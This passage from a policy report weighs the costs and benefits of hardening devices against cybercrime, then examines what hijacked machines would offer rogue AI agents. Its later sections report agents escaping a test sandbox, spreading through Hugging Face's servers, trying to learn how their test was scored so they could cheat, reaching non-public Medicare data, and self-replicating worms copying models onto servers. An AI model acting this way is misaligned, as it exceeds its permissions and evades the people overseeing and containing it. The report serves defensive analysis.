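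The government later dropped the claim. RPC's *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2023), an opinion from the independent committee that reviews British regulation, explains that there was too little evidence for the assumed reduction. The revised assessment removed the benefits from the total and instead estimated how many incidents the law would have to prevent to cover its costs. The official net value fell from a gain of £6.8 billion to a loss of £193 million, although nobody had found that the law would do less good. RPC considered the new version more robust.

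The table shows how the original estimates change if the rules prevent half as many incidents. It counts all the EU costs as annual, which overstates the Act's costs.

| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | UK product rules, 2021 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | €36.7bn | £0.2bn over ten years |
| Assumed fall in incidents | 20–33% | 50% |
| Benefit | €180–290bn a year | £7.0bn over ten years |
| Benefit with that fall halved | €90–145bn a year | £3.5bn over ten years |
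| Net benefit with that fall halved | €53–108bn a year | £3.3bn over ten years |

Both still pass comfortably. In DCMS's worst case, though, the benefits were £979 million and the costs £599 million, so halving the benefits turns a gain into a loss of about £110 million.

An error in the loss estimate could matter much more. The Commission's figures imply that incidents cost EU companies roughly €900 billion a year, or about 6 per cent of the EU's national income. The UK government estimated that significant attacks cost British businesses 0.5 per cent of national income. At the British rate, EU companies would lose about €70 billion a year, and the Act would save them €14 billion to €23 billion, or €7 billion to €12 billion if it reduced losses by half as much. Both ranges are below the Act's €36.7 billion cost. If most of that cost is one-off and manufacturers spread it over five years,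 it comes to about €7 billion a year, and the Act roughly breaks even at the lower range of savings.

The British rules are a safer investment because they cost so little. On the 2021 figures, they would pay for themselves by preventing 1.5 per cent of incidents. Even if DCMS overestimated the losses tenfold, the rules would only have to prevent 15 per cent.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

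The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations 2023 have applied since 29 April 2024. They require manufacturers to state a minimum period for security updates but don't set its length.

In the EU, rules under the Radio Equipment Directive have required basic network, privacy and fraud protection in new internet-connected wireless devices since August 2025. Under the Cyber Resilience Act as adopted in 2024, manufacturers have also had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, including for products they sold before then. The Act's main duties, on secure design, testing and updates, start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then normally have to support a product for at least five years.

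The improvement that these laws will bring anyway isn't a benefit of a new programme. But the laws do very little about routers and cameras people already own. A household that replaces its router this winter may get one that doesn't meet the stricter rules, which is a reason not to rush into mass replacement.

### When a company should stop spending

A company can spend too much on security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built the standard model of how much to spend. In their model, somebody attacks a company's asset with probability t, an attack succeeds with probability v, and a successful attack causes a loss of λ. Without further spending, the expected loss is t × v × λ. Spending on security lowers v, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before.

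Suppose a workshop faces a 20 per cent chance of an attack each year, half of attacks would succeed, and a successful one would cost $500,000. The expected loss is $50,000 a year. Spending $5,000 a year on hardening would halve that loss, saving $25,000. A second $5,000 would reduce it to about $16,700, saving about $8,300 more. A third would reduce it to $12,500, saving about $4,200, which is less than the $5,000 spent, so the workshop should stop at a little over $10,000.

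That is about a fifth of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two broad families of curves like this one, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37 per cent. They also found that the most vulnerable systems are not always the ones to protect, because they can be extremely expensive to secure. An old router with no updates is a reasonable example, though its owner can unplug it.

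The limit rests on several assumptions. The company makes a single spending decision and cares only about the average outcome. It faces one threat and cannot make an attack less likely. Its loss is not catastrophic, and the model explicitly excludes national and public assets. Protection improves smoothly with spending, so even a few dollars help a little. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later explanation of the model, notes that other researchers extended the 37 per cent rule to many more cases and also found cases where it fails.

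Device replacement may be one of them. In the previous section's invented router example, a $60 replacement prevented $13.50 of harm to the owner and $100 of harm to strangers. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, extended the model to include harm to others and found that this raises the best level of spending by at most 37 per cent of that harm. For the router, the limit on spending would be about $42, or 37 per cent of the total harm, which seems to rule out a replacement that gains society $53.50. The two answers differ because the model assumes that people buy security a little at a time and never remove the whole risk, while the example assumes that one purchase removes all of it.

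Gordon and Loeb's model also doesn't predict whether a company will spend as much as it should. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2024), published by the Bank of Canada, models firms whose security spending is hidden from their clients. In this model, firms spend too little, and either a minimum standard or a law that moves losses from clients to firms corrects the problem. The two models are compatible, because a company can spend well below Gordon and Loeb's limit and still need a rule to make it spend more.

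For households, time is a bigger problem than money. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) argues that people who ignore security advice are being sensible. The advice protects them from a small risk, but following it takes everyone effort every day, including the great majority who would never have become victims. Herley, a Microsoft researcher, calculated that if users spent one minute a day checking web addresses for phishing, their time would be worth about a hundred times all the money lost to phishing.

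The same arithmetic counts against campaigns that tell people to update their routers. If 130 million American households each spent half an hour a year on it, and their time was worth $15 an hour, the cost would be $975 million, about three times the high estimate of what hardening would save Americans in proxy fraud. But Herley's objection is to advice, and a router that updates itself at night takes almost none of its owner's time. The objection is therefore a good argument for having manufacturers do the work.

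### What else the money could buy

*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) objected to security spending more generally. It separated what criminals take from what everyone else spends because of them. One of its examples was a botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010. The botnet earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on spam prevention. According to slides by Clayton (2020), a co-author of the paper, purely online crime cost each person around 10 cents and defence around $100.

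They repeated the study in 2019 and reached much the same conclusion. Schneier (2019), in *The Cost of Cybercrime*, quotes their view that society should spend less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on response. They thought the authorities were particularly bad at prosecuting people who run the infrastructure that other criminals use, such as botnet operators. A few botnet operators can supply thousands of fraudsters.

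The 10-cent figure is out of date. At $7.5 billion a year, ransomware alone costs about 90 cents for every person in the world, and that estimate is probably low. Crime might also be much higher without spending on defence, so a large defence bill doesn't prove that the money is wasted. The bigger problem with relying on arrests is that they leave the devices open to the next operator, as happened when new botnets followed the March 2026 police action. Arrests and hardening probably work better together, because arrests remove the people who know how to run a botnet and hardening slows their successors in building another.

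Backups compete with hardening for the same company budget. Hardening works only against break-ins through the equipment it covers. Backups help however the attackers got in, though they can't undo the theft of data. The middle estimate was that hardening would prevent 12 per cent of ransomware losses, so backups are the better purchase if the same money spent on them would prevent more. This seems likely for a company that has never tested its backups, but one that tests them every month would gain more from fixing its firewall.

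Internet providers can act for millions of customers at once. They can drop traffic with forged return addresses, which attackers need for amplification attacks, and temporarily cut off a device that is flooding a target. Neither step requires the owner to understand routers. These steps work less well against residential proxies, because a fraudster's bank login looks like any other visit to a bank. Providers would still get little of the benefit themselves.

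Banks are better placed to stop fraud. They can delay an unusually large first payment, check that the account name matches the person the customer means to pay, or phone the customer. These controls apply to scams in which victims send the money themselves, which make up most reported losses, and to many account takeovers. Americans reported losing $20.9 billion in 2025, and the controls would match the high estimate for hardening household devices if they stopped only 1.5 per cent of that. They also delay honest payments, and a scammer can coach a victim through the bank's questions. Still, someone who only wanted to reduce fraud would probably start with banks before TV boxes.

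### How AI changes the price

All these cost estimates are based on people writing, testing and checking the software. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Anthropic's model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases it first had to fix bugs it had found. Such a proof covers every input within its stated limits, whereas an ordinary test tries only some. This work used to be so expensive that few people attempted it. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

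The proofs cover less than "verified" might suggest. One shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error, but only for programs that do one thing at a time and inputs up to a set size. A real device combines dozens of libraries with the manufacturer's own code, and any unverified part can contain a flaw. A proof about memory errors also doesn't protect against a default password, or against a manufacturer like Videostrong that installs malware itself.

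Even so, AI could make the product rules cheaper. The Commission's estimate of €36.7 billion includes €13.1 billion for secure design and €8.1 billion for testing. If AI halved both, the total would fall to about €26 billion. Small manufacturers would gain most, because they have to hire consultants for work that large companies do in-house. Volunteers who maintain free software would gain too, provided somebody pays for the AI and the volunteers don't have to sort through thousands of poor bug reports.

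Installing updates may cost more, because the tools that help manufacturers find flaws will lead to more patches, and companies were already falling behind on patches in 2025. AI agents could do some of the testing and installation, but only if companies let them administer their firewalls, which is itself a risk. Cheaper proofs don't help equipment whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates.

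### Three packages with real losses

Applying the net benefit formula to the earlier loss ranges gives rough estimates for three packages. The estimates are for the United States, because the fraud figures are American, and they assume that American victims bear two-fifths of worldwide losses from ransomware and DDoS attacks. They leave out advertising fraud, which the report discusses later.

For ransomware, two-fifths of $7.5 billion is $3 billion a year. Applying the earlier low, middle and high estimates gives savings of about $110 million, $370 million and $880 million.

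Savings from household devices are smaller. Hardening them would save between $20 million and $310 million in proxy fraud, with a central estimate of about $125 million. For DDoS attacks, the earlier illustration of $316 million to $3.2 billion in worldwide losses is only a guide. If 20 to 50 per cent of those losses depend on hijacked equipment, and hardening prevents 10 to 30 per cent of that share, Americans would save between $3 million and $190 million, with a central estimate of about $28 million. For the two crimes together, the savings are roughly $150 million, within a range of $25 million to $500 million. The table divides this equally between product rules and replacement, which is a guess.

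| Package | Savings, low | Middle | High | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic product rules | $12m | $75m | $250m | $140m |
| Urgent patching of edge devices | $110m | $370m | $880m | $360m |
| Mass replacement of old devices | $12m | $75m | $250m | $450m |

Basic product rules would cost American businesses about five times the British estimate of £21.8 million a year, if costs scale with population. At that cost, the rules lose money in the middle case. But most of the British cost came from the transition, and it doubled when DCMS assumed that shops would throw away 10 per cent of their stock instead of 5 per cent. Giving shops time to sell old stock would avoid much of this cost. The continuing cost was only £4.9 million a year, equivalent to about $30 million for the United States, and manufacturers that already meet British or European rules have less left to do. An American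 law that gave shops enough time would therefore probably pay for itself, though the gain would be small.

Urgent patching here includes exposed servers and a second proof of identity for remote logins, as in the ransomware estimate. It would cost $360 million a year if 600,000 organisations each spent ten more staff hours on it at $60 an hour. At that cost, the middle case almost exactly breaks even. The cost is also below Gordon and Loeb's limit, which would be about $500 million if 45 per cent of the $3 billion loss comes through this equipment. If true ransomware losses are four times as high, which is possible given the large British cases, the middle saving rises to about $1.5 billion and each organisation could spend 41 hours a year before the programme lost money. With the low estimate and losses not scaled up, each could spend only three.

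A government could improve those odds by starting with organisations whose firewalls have a flaw that criminals are already using. Insurers can find many of them by scanning the internet. Contacting 50,000 such organisations costs much less than getting 600,000 to follow a general rule, and should still provide much of the benefit.

Mass replacement would clearly cost more than it saves. The estimate assumes 30 million old devices, each costing $60 to replace plus an hour of the owner's time worth $15, with the total spread over five years. A device would have to cause at least $15 a year in preventable harm to justify replacing it, but the middle estimate is $2.50 a year. Even the high estimate of savings covers only a little over half the cost.

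The household packages have the best chance of paying for themselves if they reduce advertising fraud. If the earlier calculation based on Juniper's doubtful estimate is right, Americans' share of the saving would be about $340 million a year. Splitting that equally across the packages would raise the middle estimate of each one's saving to about $245 million a year. Product rules would then save more than they cost, even if they cost $140 million a year, but mass replacement would still cost about $205 million a year more than it saved.

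Replacing only the devices that criminals already control looks more promising. Replacing two million would cost $30 million a year on the same assumptions, and internet providers can identify many of them from the traffic they send. The saving would depend on how quickly criminals could hijack others from the remaining 28 million. If that took only a few weeks, the programme would have bought two million new routers with little effect on crime, so it would make sense to try it in one region first and count the hijacked devices there six months later.

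## Which machines AI agents can use and what hardening denies them

The savings estimated so far come from stopping human criminals, who use hijacked devices to extort ransoms, send attack traffic and connect from innocent-looking addresses. A rogue AI agent might use the devices for the same purposes, and might also run on them. How much hardening would hinder the agent depends on what it needs and which machines can provide it.

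### Four uses for a hijacked machine

An AI agent has two parts. A language model decides what to do next, and a much smaller program carries out the model's commands on a computer and feeds back the results. The small program can run almost anywhere, but an agent can run its own model only on an unusually powerful machine.

Nearly any machine can give an AI agent network access and hide the source of its traffic. An agent could use home routers and VPN gateways for this, much as criminals do. That would make it harder to find the computers that run its model. Somebody would have to find those computers to switch the agent off.

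Machines also hold credentials and data. One stolen password or access key may open dozens of other machines without the agent finding a flaw in any of them, and a file may contain the information the agent was looking for. Finally, some equipment controls physical systems, such as water pumps, electrical switches, factory machines or building doors. Damage to these systems can hurt people, and restoring from a backup won't undo it.

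The table gives a rough judgement of what each class of equipment offers.

| Equipment | Power to run a capable model | Reach and cover | Credentials and data | Physical control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home routers, cameras, TV boxes | None | Household addresses in huge numbers | Camera footage, a few saved logins | Little |
| Company firewalls and VPN gateways | None | A way into an organisation | Staff logins | Only through other machines |
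| Ordinary office and cloud servers | Slow at best | Fast connections | Often the most | Only through other machines |
| Servers and workstations with large graphics processors | Yes | Fast connections | Research data, model files | Little |
| Industrial and building controllers | None | Some | Little | Direct |

### Why a router can't run the model

A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that its developer sets by training. In a standard model, the computer goes through all of them for every word or part of a word it produces. It therefore has to keep them in memory, and the amount it needs is easy to estimate:

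Memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Qwen3.6-27B, a model anyone can download, has 27 billion parameters. In a common format that uses two bytes per parameter, they take up 54 gigabytes (GB). Storing them less precisely, in one byte or half a byte each, reduces that to 27 GB or 13.5 GB, usually with some loss of quality. A home router might have 0.5 GB of memory, and its own software fills much of that. The 54 GB version would need 108 times the router's entire memory, and the 13.5 GB version would need 27 times.

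The memory also has to be fast, which is why graphics processors matter. A machine has to read the whole model to produce each piece of text. An A100, a common data-centre graphics processor, has 80 GB of memory and can read roughly 2,000 GB a second, so it can produce about 37 pieces a second with the 54 GB model. An ordinary server may have enough memory to hold the model but read it at only 200 GB a second, which gives fewer than four pieces a second.

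In principle, a botnet could pool 27 routers, each holding a slice of the compressed model, if they had nothing else in memory. Every piece of text would have to pass through all 27 in turn. At 30 milliseconds per step, a reply of 1,000 pieces would take about 14 minutes, plus the time the routers needed for their calculations.

So an agent that needs a machine to run on would look in data centres, universities and engineering firms. Home gaming computers are a partial exception, because a good one can hold the 13.5 GB version. Replacing the home's router might close one route to the computer, but it wouldn't fix a flaw in the computer itself. Half a gigabyte holds at most a billion parameters at half a byte each. That is too few for this kind of work today, but it may eventually be enough because small models keep improving.

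### A worm that does its reasoning elsewhere

A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of break-in methods, so owners could stop one by patching the flaws it used. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that works out a separate attack for each machine. It uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware.

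They released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated servers, workstations and small connected devices. Nobody guided it after the start. On average it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and put working copies of itself on 20.4, or 70 and 62 per cent of the network. (The paper gives the higher figure as 73.8 per cent, but that is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 flaws the worm correctly identified, not by the 33 machines.)

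Five of the machines represented computers with graphics processors, and the worm was designed to rely on such computers for all its reasoning. Copies on the other 28 sent queries to a model running elsewhere and acted on the replies. Small devices therefore extended the worm's reach, but they would have been useless without a powerful machine somewhere. Each target took hundreds of replies from the model, so 14 minutes a reply would be far too slow.

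Guan and colleagues had only 30 graphics processors, so in the main runs every copy of the worm used a shared pool for its reasoning. In a separate test, the worm set up its model on a machine with a real graphics processor in 69 per cent of 32 attempts. The researchers accept that the shared pool may have made the worm spread faster than it would from a single powerful machine. The small devices were virtual too, so the experiment doesn't show that the worm's software would fit on an actual camera.

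The network was also very easy to attack. The researchers had planted at least one flaw in every machine, every machine could reach every other, and there was no antivirus software or active firewall. Even so, only 44 per cent of the attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, and the worm needed about five days to reach half the network. A real company would have had time to notice, especially as the worm had no features for hiding itself. The researchers left these out on purpose, but a criminal would include them.

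Damage from a worm that a criminal launched would count as ordinary crime under the rule set out earlier. The experiment is still relevant to rogue agents because it shows which machines any agent would need.

### Copying a whole model

Guan's worm mostly copied its small program. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. An agent had to break into a server, copy a complete language model onto it and get that model to answer requests.

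| Model directing the attack | Model it copied | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) |

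These figures leave out runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so it succeeded in only 15 per cent of all its runs. Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring a model's ability, but not for predicting its behaviour. The researchers also told every agent to break in and make the copy, so the results don't show whether an agent would try this unprompted.

The success rate rose from 6 per cent with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, to 81 per cent with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Stronger models have come out since, so the best success rate on the same task is probably now higher.

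The task was deliberately easy. Each server ran a web application with a single simple flaw and no second layer of defence, so fixing that flaw would have closed the intended route. Each server also had access to at least one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The larger Qwen model has 122 billion parameters and would need 244 GB at two bytes per parameter, so it had to be compressed to fit on the two 80 GB processors that ran it. In the real world, an agent would first have to find a server with comparable hardware and a flaw it could exploit.

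In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Air and colleagues had prepared each server and told each copy where to find the next. In their repeated tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19 per cent for the first copy to 9 per cent for the second and 6 per cent for the third.

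The Claude and GPT agents copied a Qwen model because they couldn't access their own model files, which stay on Anthropic's and OpenAI's computers. A rogue agent based on such a model would have to steal those files, switch to a model that anyone can download, or keep running on its developer's computers. If it stole the files, it would probably need several large graphics processors to run them, so even fewer owners would have machines it could use.

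### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, while still running on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could hack with some of their usual safeguards off. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, but they got out through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a server that gave them software packages.

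Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had made contact through an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had a test task that was unintentionally impossible. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrative access in several clusters, which are groups of servers managed together. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and sent traffic through it. They used someone's exposed login to store files on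 another service.

All of these were servers or cloud accounts, and the agents used them to reach other systems and to get credentials and data. OpenAI describes no attempt by the agents to run a model on the machines they entered. The agents had no need to, because OpenAI was already running their models. OpenAI also doesn't mention home routers, cameras or TV boxes.

Ordinary hardening would have blocked some of the steps but not others.

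| What the agents did | What let them through | What might have blocked them |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the internet from the test environment | Previously unknown flaws in Artifactory | Stricter isolation, since no patch existed |
| Got into Hugging Face | Exposed user credentials and flaws in its data processing | Revoking the credentials and isolating the servers that open strangers' files |
| Spread through Hugging Face | Stored keys with wide permissions | Fewer, narrower and shorter-lived keys |
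| Sent traffic through the Modal customer's application | A flaw in an application that needed no login | Requiring a login |
| Took over one of OpenAI's own machines on 19 July | A recently published flaw in Linux | Fast patching |

Installing updates would have helped only with the last step, which OpenAI says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, has since fixed the software's flaws, eight of which are listed in its release notes (Willison, 2026), but those fixes were not available in early July. The flaws at Hugging Face were in how its own system handled datasets, so it had no outside update to install either.

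Hugging Face was less well protected than OpenAI implied when it concluded that agents can now successfully attack "hardened production environments". Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* points out that the servers that opened strangers' files were not adequately isolated. A single stored object held 136 keys, and the agents used one key to register 181 devices without setting off an alert. Hugging Face's systems also blocked many of the agents' attempts over several days, but nobody followed them up. Kaspersky sells security products and was writing with hindsight, but Hugging Face's repairs support its criticism. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported that it had closed the attack routes through its data processing, revoked the affected credentials, rebuilt the servers and tightened its controls.

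So familiar measures could probably have contained the attack, but they are expensive. Dividing an internal network and limiting each key's permissions can take months of engineering. The patching package costed earlier allowed each organisation ten extra staff hours a year, far too few for that work.

OpenAI's first response shows that one repair may achieve little. In early July it found that agents had taken over Artifactory, and by 6 July it had fixed the flaw they were using. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the agents had rebuilt their message board by a different route two days later. A monitoring tool had already raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call traced the activity to the test and decided they didn't need to stop it, a mistake that hardening would not have corrected.

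### The Medicare portal

Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time.

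This looks very much like displacement. The institute's defences worked, and the agent went to an easier target. Displacement may be common among agents looking for information, because several organisations often hold similar data, but an agent looking for one particular file has fewer targets to choose from.

People disagree about whether the OpenAI agent's access to the Australian Medicare portal was a hack. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that old versions of the site's code sent visitors to an address that required no login. If so, the agent may have gone where the site directed it. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense.

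OpenAI's security team described more than that in its email to the Australian government. It wrote that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions "without a private account or password". The model used this to read parts of internal program files and settings, list files, and create a small test file. Visitors to a statistics website don't normally create files on its server, and the government's security staff later confirmed a vulnerability. Both accounts may be true, because an address that should have required a login could also have accepted instructions it should have refused.

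On either account, the machine was a public server that gave strangers more access than its owner intended. Closing or restricting that interface, which is ordinary hardening, would probably have stopped the agent, as would keeping non-public files on a separate machine. It is unclear whether an update would have helped, because neither OpenAI nor the government has explained the flaw in enough detail.

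The direct harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials, and the prime minister said no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). But OpenAI didn't tell the government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. A criminal could presumably have used the same weakness during that time, which supports the no-regret argument.

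### When patching is too slow

Guan and colleagues included three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the worm's model had finished training. The worm looked up published information about the flaws and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61 per cent). At OpenAI on 19 July, agents also adapted published attack code for a recent Linux flaw and took over the machine they were running on.

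This makes slow patching less useful. Verizon reports a median of 43 days for a complete fix. In a hypothetical case where attackers need 30 days to start using a newly published flaw, a company that takes 43 days to patch is exposed for 13 days, and one that takes 21 days isn't exposed at all. If agents need only three days, the slower company is exposed for 40 days and the faster one for 18. Patching faster still removes 22 days of exposure, but an agent that searches around the clock may need only one or two of the remaining 18.

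The 61 per cent success rate covers two kinds of flaw. Two of the three flaws only help an attacker who can already run commands on the machine, and the worm succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts on those. An attacker can use the third over the network, and the worm succeeded in 13 of 27 attempts on it. An agent that never gets onto a machine can't use the first kind, however soon it learns about the flaw. Closing exposed services and removing default passwords therefore protect a company while it waits for a patch.

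Old flaws matter too. The test network included a 2017 flaw that the WannaCry worm had used, and in the Verizon data, criminals were still trying old flaws almost daily. A company that installs updates two months late still removes these flaws, which might be the only ones a less capable agent can use. Slow patching therefore keeps most of its value against older flaws, although it loses most of it against the newest.

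### Closing routes

Failure also sets agents back less than it does human attackers. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack achieved nothing, and a person might have given up after so many failures.

That changes which kinds of hardening are worth most. If each attempt on a machine has a 44 per cent chance of success, and the attempts are independent, at least one of five will succeed 94 per cent of the time. If hardening halves the chance to 22 per cent, an agent that makes ten attempts instead of five still gets in 92 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and Guan's worm never got into some machines despite repeated tries. But the arithmetic is a reason to prefer measures that remove a route altogether over measures that make it less likely to work.

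Dividing a network into isolated groups can limit how far a worm spreads, even if every flaw remains. In the experiment, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines. If the test network had been split into three unconnected groups of 11, a worm that started in one group could have reached at most 11 machines. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks this way and having each machine check every request, including those from neighbouring machines.

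Isolation can fail, as it did at OpenAI. The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but it could reach Artifactory, a service that many agents shared and that could fetch files from outside. Most companies have a similar shared service, such as a backup system or an update server, that every group of machines has to reach. Attackers will concentrate on these services, so a company that divides its network has to protect them particularly well. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each purpose, so that one flaw isn't enough to let an attacker through.

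Revoking credentials is cheaper and works against agents of any ability, because a revoked key no longer gives access. The agents had found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. Leaked keys can also outlast a clean-up. On 19 July, agents in a separate test at OpenAI found key material that earlier agents had left behind, and used it to regain administrator access to Artifactory. But an owner can only revoke a key after realising that it has leaked.

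Owners of large graphics processors can also let their servers exchange large files only with approved addresses. An agent has to copy a model onto a server before running it there, and this rule might prevent the transfer. Copying a 54 GB model is hard to hide, but it takes only about seven minutes at one gigabit per second, so an alarm that someone reads the next morning won't prevent it.

The evidence from 2026 doesn't cover physical systems, because neither experiment included industrial controllers and the agents at Hugging Face and Medicare didn't touch any. The general argument for isolation seems at least as strong for these systems, since a pump controller rarely needs to be reachable from the internet and many controllers are difficult to update.

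Home routers and TV boxes can offer an agent little except reach and cover, which it can often get elsewhere. The agents at Hugging Face passed commands and results through public websites, including Hugging Face itself, and sent traffic through the Modal customer's application. Securing every TV box in America would have made little difference to them. If reputable services started blocking an agent's traffic, home devices might become more useful to it, as they are to fraudsters. But the agent could rent a residential proxy, as fraudsters do, unless hardening had made proxies scarce for everyone.

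## Whether hardening's contribution to AI safety is overstated

A rogue agent could make some use of other people's machines, but it might not need them. Hardening can therefore only partly reduce the danger from AI agents, and advocates could easily overstate how much it helps.

### What hardening can do

The case for hardening as AI safety is strongest for agents of modest ability. According to *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* (Sabin, 2026), AI agents could overwhelm the internet's defences just by using familiar hacking methods faster. Hardening devices against those methods takes away what less capable agents rely on.

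Hardening also gives people time to respond. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three US agencies listed ten voluntary practices for handling rogue agents in October 2026, from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting. Somebody has to notice the agent, work out what it is doing and cut off the machines it is using. If hardening makes an agent take two days instead of an hour to cross a network, staff may catch it partway. But the extra time doesn't help if nobody acts on the alarm, as happened at OpenAI in June.

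Hardening also reduces damage to essential services. The FBI has warned that hackers are using AI agents to automate attacks on governments and critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). A water company that takes its pump controllers off the internet protects its customers from those hackers. The same step would also protect them from a rogue AI agent, but the company's managers have reason to take it even if they have no opinion about superintelligence.

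Buterin also argues that an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so it might be deterred from attacking if the attack was very likely to fail at least in part. He was writing mainly about biological weapons, but the argument also applies to hacking if an attack needs several things to go right at once. Suppose an agent has to take over five separate systems on the same night. With a 95 per cent chance of success at each, it succeeds at all five 77 per cent of the time. If hardening lowers each chance to 80 per cent, that falls to 33 per cent. Trying again doesn't help much, because the first failure may alert everyone.

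Deterrence works only on an agent that weighs its chances and cares about getting caught. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept going through thousands of failed actions, so they don't look easy to deter.

### A rough estimate

Hardening's contribution to AI safety depends on how much of the danger runs through hijacked machines, and on how often hardening would stop an agent from using them:

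Share of serious AI risk removed = share of the risk that requires hijacked outside equipment × fraction of those attempts that hardening stops

"Outside" means equipment that the agent's developer doesn't own and the agent hasn't rented. "Requires" is meant strictly, so if an agent would choose to hijack a server but could rent one instead, the risk it poses doesn't count towards the share.

The table shows the share of all serious AI risk that hardening would remove if between 5 and 50 per cent of that risk requires hijacked equipment and hardening stops between 2 and 20 per cent of attempts to hijack it. These ranges are illustrative, because nobody has measured either input.

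| Risk that requires hijacked equipment | Hardening stops 2% | Hardening stops 6% | Hardening stops 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 16% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| 50% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

Estimates of how much AI risk hardening would remove range from 0.1 to 10 per cent, with about 1 per cent in the middle. For the figure to reach 10 per cent, half the risk would have to depend on hijacked machines, and hardening would have to stop a fifth of that half.

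### How much of the danger needs hijacked machines

The best reason for a low figure is that agents already work inside AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined agents used at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the potential for a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that these agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. An agent that starts inside its developer's systems doesn't need anyone's router or firewall to begin a rogue deployment. The agents that Wijk and colleagues investigated attacked Hugging Face while still running on OpenAI's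 computers.

An agent with money could also rent graphics processors, perhaps through a front company or a person it had hired. Patching other people's servers would not prevent this, so the cloud company would have to identify its real customer.

Some routes to catastrophe hardly involve hacking. Buterin lists three ways an AI might take over the world: it hacks our computers, it creates a super-plague, or it persuades us either to trust it or to distrust each other. He doesn't say how likely each is. If they were equally likely, hacking would account for a third of the danger, and some of that third wouldn't require hijacking outside machines.

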